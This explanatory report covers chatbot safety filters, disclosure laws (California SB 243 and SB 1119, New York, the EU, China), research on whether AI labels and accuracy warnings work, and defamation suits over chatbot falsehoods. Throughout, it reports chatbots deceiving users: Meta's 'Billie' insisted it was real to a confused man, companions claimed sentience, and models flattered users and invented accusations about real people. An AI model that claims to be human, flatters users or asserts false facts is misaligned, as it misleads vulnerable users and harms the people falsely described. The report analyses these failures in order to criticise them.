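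The seven languages were French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The figures don't cover Korean, which Lee Luda's users spoke, or Persian, in which the ADL found leading chatbots worse at rejecting antisemitism. Meta leaves testing in other languages to developers.

OpenAI's report includes results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from exam questions that the model answered as a chatbot. They show that the model understands those languages, but they don't measure how well it applies a policy in them. It could still misjudge slang, irony and coded insults.

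### Plausible falsehoods

Filters are weakest against ordinary false statements. They can recognize a slur from the text alone, but an invented date looks the same as a real one. Llama Guard's rules cover only a few kinds of falsehood, such as defamation and false information about how to vote. Meta warns that judging these categories may require current factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for uses where these categories matter.

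A language model used as a filter may have no more information than the chatbot it checks. On a test of short factual answers, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 14% of the questions right and 82% wrong without web access. It could apply a policy against false medical claims to the one about quartz crystals, because nearly all medical writing contradicts it. Like the chatbot, it would need a search tool to check a claim about a little-known painter, and the operator's records to check one about last Saturday's chess game.

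Billie's claim was much easier to check. A chatbot is never a real person, has no flat and cannot meet anyone for a drink, so a filter can recognise such claims as false without outside knowledge. Meta could have added a rule against them, and a developer using a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can do so without retraining it. The filter would sometimes interrupt a romance between a user and a character who both "live" in New York. But Wongbandue asked more than once whether Billie was real, so the filter could have stopped the chatbot at several points.

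## California's companion chatbot law and whether disclosure works

Wongbandue's chat with Billie included a notice that the messages came from AI, but it had scrolled off the screen. Several governments now require companies to tell users that they are talking to software. California's governor signed one such law, SB 243, in October 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes 2025 as the first year in which several states introduced or passed bills specifically about chatbots.

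Disclosure can mean telling users that they are talking to an AI, that its statements may be false, or that a character is fictional. SB 243 requires only the first, and not always for adults.

### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like replies, and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition does not mention how the company markets the product.

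The law's definition of a companion chatbot clearly covers Replika and may cover ChatGPT. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that the definition likely covers some general-purpose chatbots if they can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user asks them to. This matters a lot in practice because most people who seek emotional support from chatbots use general-purpose ones.

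The law exempts:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, research or technical help
- video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions

The word "only" narrows the first exemption. An assistant that writes spreadsheets and also discusses a user's divorce is not used only for productivity. A tavern keeper character in a fantasy game is exempt if it sticks to the game, but not if it can also talk about the player's real break-up.

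### What companies must tell users

An operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person talking to it would be misled into thinking it was. Otherwise, the operator does not have to tell adults that the chatbot is an AI. A company whose app store page, sign-up screen and menus all mention AI could argue that it owes adult users no further notice of this kind. Operators must also tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

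The reasonable-person test poorly suits someone like Wongbandue, whose stroke had left him easily confused, because a court would ask what an ordinary person would have believed. Billie's "I'm REAL" and its blue check mark would help to show that an ordinary person could be misled, but the law does not forbid a chatbot from telling an adult that it is real. The law also does not specify how long the notice must stay on the screen.

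If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. During continuing conversations, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Character.AI's users averaged about 75 minutes a day, so a young person who spent that long each day on another app would never see the reminder.

SB 243 also bars companies from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referrals to a crisis line. From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a company detects distress well, that it has many distressed users, or that its filter reacts to harmless messages.

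Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order to stop the violation, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) points out that this right to sue is new. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, but that law did not let individuals sue companies.

None of these duties concerns the truth of a chatbot's statements. A companion could display a fully compliant notice and still tell an adult that the Earth is flat, that vaccines are a plot, or that the user made a promise they never made. The law also does not address insults, stereotypes or political slant. A user injured by a false medical claim would have to rely on other laws, which SB 243 leaves in place.

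### Adam's Law

California amended SB 243 within its first year. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who consulted ChatGPT before killing himself. The new law could set a national standard for chatbot rules, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026).

Adam's Law goes beyond notices and restricts what a chatbot may tell a child. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from:

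- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device
- discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult

Several of these rules match failures found in chat logs. The rule on flattery directly addresses sycophancy. But a child who writes a first poem deserves more encouragement than a literary critic would give, so companies and courts will have to decide how much praise is too much.

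By default, chatbots will limit children to one-hour sessions and two hours a day, and will not remember earlier conversations. Parents can change these settings. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, companies must assess several risks to children, including unlawful discrimination. This is the first time California's companion chatbot rules have addressed bias. But a false statement about history or science still does not break the rules unless it causes one of the harms listed in the law.

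Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong note that the proposed state regulations on age checks would not accept a user's own statement as proof. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The first independent audits are due by January 1, 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from them until 2032, which will probably cover most companion apps.

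The amendment appears to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's special notices for minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacements don't start until July 1. In between, companies must tell a child that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled, which is the same rule that applies to adults. Companies can and should keep the old reminders until the new ones start.

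### New York, the European Union and China

New York's law is older and in one way stricter. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires that every user receive a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. The requirement applies even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person.

New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion more narrowly than California's law does. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. It excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general assistant is therefore more likely to fall outside New York's law than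 outside California's.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under New York's AI companion law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. Another New York law, on unsafe chatbot features for children, takes effect in June 2027, as reported in *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

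Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots of every kind so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly. A character in a single-player video game can qualify for it, but a chatbot open to the general public usually cannot, because its users include children and people with cognitive disabilities.

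Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases, but AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders because users may become attached. The guidelines also call for disclosure whenever a user asks what the chatbot is or seems likely to be confused about it. They are not binding, but they fit the case of Wongbandue, who asked repeatedly, better than a reminder every three hours does.

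| Law | In force since | Who must be told it is an AI | When | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Known minors, and adults if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours for known minors; no schedule for adults | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York | November 5, 2025 | All users | At the start, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
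| EU, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | All users, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Mitrani reports the New York penalty in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and the legal news site Mondaq reports the European one. The EU also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, a rule that has applied since December 2, 2026, to systems that were on the market before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). These marks help software identify AI text but don't help a person reading a chat.

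China's rules on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services" took effect on July 15, 2026. Five government agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the rules limit how models behave and make companies liable for breaches. A December 2025 draft called for a pop-up after two hours of continuous use.

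### Three notices that correct different mistakes

The notice "This is an AI" corrects the mistaken belief that a person is writing. It could have helped Wongbandue if he had seen it at the right moment, but it would not have helped Allan Brooks, who already knew that ChatGPT was software.

"This may be wrong" is about the content of the replies. It does not show the user which ones to check.

A user who reads "This character is fictional" learns that the character's life story is made up, but not whether its advice is made up too. Someone who accepts that a psychiatrist character never went to medical school may still assume that the app's developer has checked what the character says about antidepressants.

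Companies often combine these notices, as Character.AI does below its chat box. The California, New York and EU laws require only the first of the three notices for adults.

### Do AI labels change what people believe?

The case for labels depends on what people do after reading them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* express the hope that knowing they are dealing with AI will help people "calibrate their trust" and avoid misinformation.

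Telling people that they are talking to a machine can have a large effect if they did not already know. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A voice chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as skilled human staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. But those customers had expected a person, whereas someone who downloads Replika has already chosen to talk to an AI and learns nothing from the same disclosure.

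Labels have had less effect on whether people accept an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human expert had written it, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants given a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved or how accurate they found the message.

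This result is closely relevant to chatbots that mislead people about the world, because the message persuaded participants even though they knew its source. However, they read only one message about a policy, while users can grow familiar with a companion chatbot over weeks.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, but the effect was only a third as large as that of labelling it false. The label lowered trust even when the headline was true or a human had written it. A label like this makes people more doubtful in general, without necessarily making them better at spotting errors.

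Labels also affect how much comfort people take from a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues found that people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). Labels might therefore help keep lonely people from becoming too attached, but they can also take away some of the support those people were looking for.

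### Do accuracy warnings work?

A general warning can make people reject good answers along with bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a warning leads the user to reject ten at random. On average, the user avoids two errors and loses eight correct answers, so the warning has reduced trust but left the user worse informed.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of discouraging blind trust in a model's advice, one of which was a disclaimer. Four hundred people answered logic questions and estimation tasks alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their answers. The three methods reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to follow the advice.

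Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

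A chatbot can express doubt at the right moments only if it tends to be less certain when it is wrong. The scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues criticise reward a model for hiding its doubts, and training a companion to stay in character can also push it to sound sure. A permanent notice at the bottom of the screen costs a company almost nothing. Training a model to express doubt when it should is much harder, and none of the notice laws examined here requires it.

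### The dispute over reminders

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human may harm some users. They doubt that reminders will do much for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot, because these people already know it is not human. Some confide in it because software will not gossip about them or think less of them, and reminders could lead them to confide more.

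They worry more about isolated people. If a chatbot is someone's main source of comfort, a message that it is not human may deepen the loneliness that led them to use it, and may arrive just as they are describing a crisis.

*Too human and not human enough* (2022), an earlier study by the two researchers and colleagues, analyzed 582 posts on r/replika. Users felt that their companion had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. A person can know that Replika is a program and still feel guilty about logging off, just as people feel sorry for characters in novels. This supports the view that attachment does not depend on a factual mistake. The posts do not show how often a reminder causes distress. Finding out would require researchers to assign reminders at random and follow isolated users over time.

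There is still a good case for reminders. People's awareness that they are talking to a machine varies over a long relationship, and the chatbot may contradict the notice. In the logs of people who reported serious harm, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 18 of 19 cases. A notice read once at sign-up offers little protection months later against a companion that repeatedly claims to be alive. Users' memory and judgment also vary, and a confused user such as Wongbandue may need to be told more than once.

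His case also shows why the timing of reminders matters. His exchange with Billie was so short that a reminder after three hours of continuous chat might never have appeared. New York's rule would have put a notice at the start of each day's conversation. A truthful answer when he asked would have been better still.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want companies to deceive anyone, and they call for research into when reminders help and how to word them. A truthful answer to a sincere question avoids most of their objection, because the user has asked for the information and the chatbot can respond to the person's state of mind. For example, a chatbot can disclose what it is without being cold by saying, "I'm an AI, and I'm glad you told me. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?" A pop-up on a timer cannot adapt to the user, and people may stop noticing it because they have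 seen it so often, which the Commission's guidelines call "banner blindness".

### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings can protect a company in court whether or not they change users' minds. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in from the complaint, and he then gave it a link to the document.

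ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. After Riehl tried again, it described a different lawsuit, in which the foundation accused its treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzling money. Walters, a radio host, was not the treasurer, and the real complaint did not involve him. Riehl suspected that the answer was false, confirmed it within about an hour and a half, and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

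On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT screen carried warnings that the output could be inaccurate, including about people. Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it could not read the link, and he had seen it produce made-up information before. He did not believe the accusation.

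The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI was at fault. Walters argued that the company was careless to release a system it knew could produce falsehoods, but he did not show what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI presented evidence that it had worked to reduce errors and warn users. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and he could not.

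Finally, Walters acknowledged that the statement had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before someone can seek punitive damages.

The result seems right on these facts, but people could easily read too much into it. The judge did not hold that a warning excuses every falsehood. The reader in this case was unusually sceptical and had the real complaint for comparison, and OpenAI would have won on fault or damages even without the warnings. The decision also came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

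This reasoning applies poorly to companion chatbots. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months is in a different position from an editor checking a legal document, and a companion that insists it is telling the truth weakens its own notice. Defamation law also protects the person a statement describes, who never saw the warning. If Riehl had believed the story and repeated it on air, the disclaimer on his screen would have done little to protect Walters's reputation. Meta's rule allowing false stories about real people if the chatbot added a disclaimer had the same weakness.

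### Defamation cases after Walters

Later plaintiffs have alleged facts that were missing from Walters's case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. He said he had told the company about the error months earlier and that false statements continued. A company that keeps publishing a specific claim after learning it is false cannot so easily rely on a general warning that mistakes happen. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided the point. Starbuck sued Google over similar falsehoods that October.

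Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary. If it can prove this, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that it lost money as a result, neither of which was shown in the Georgia case. A summary at the top of a search page also looks more authoritative than a chatbot's reply, so it is harder to argue that nobody would take it as fact.

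A German court took a stricter view. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false claim by Grok that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the claim on X, and the court treated it as xAI's own statement. Campact did not need to prove a financial loss because it was asking for an order to stop. German law on false statements also differs from Georgia's. The same chatbot statement, carrying the same warning, could therefore be lawful in one country and forbidden in another.
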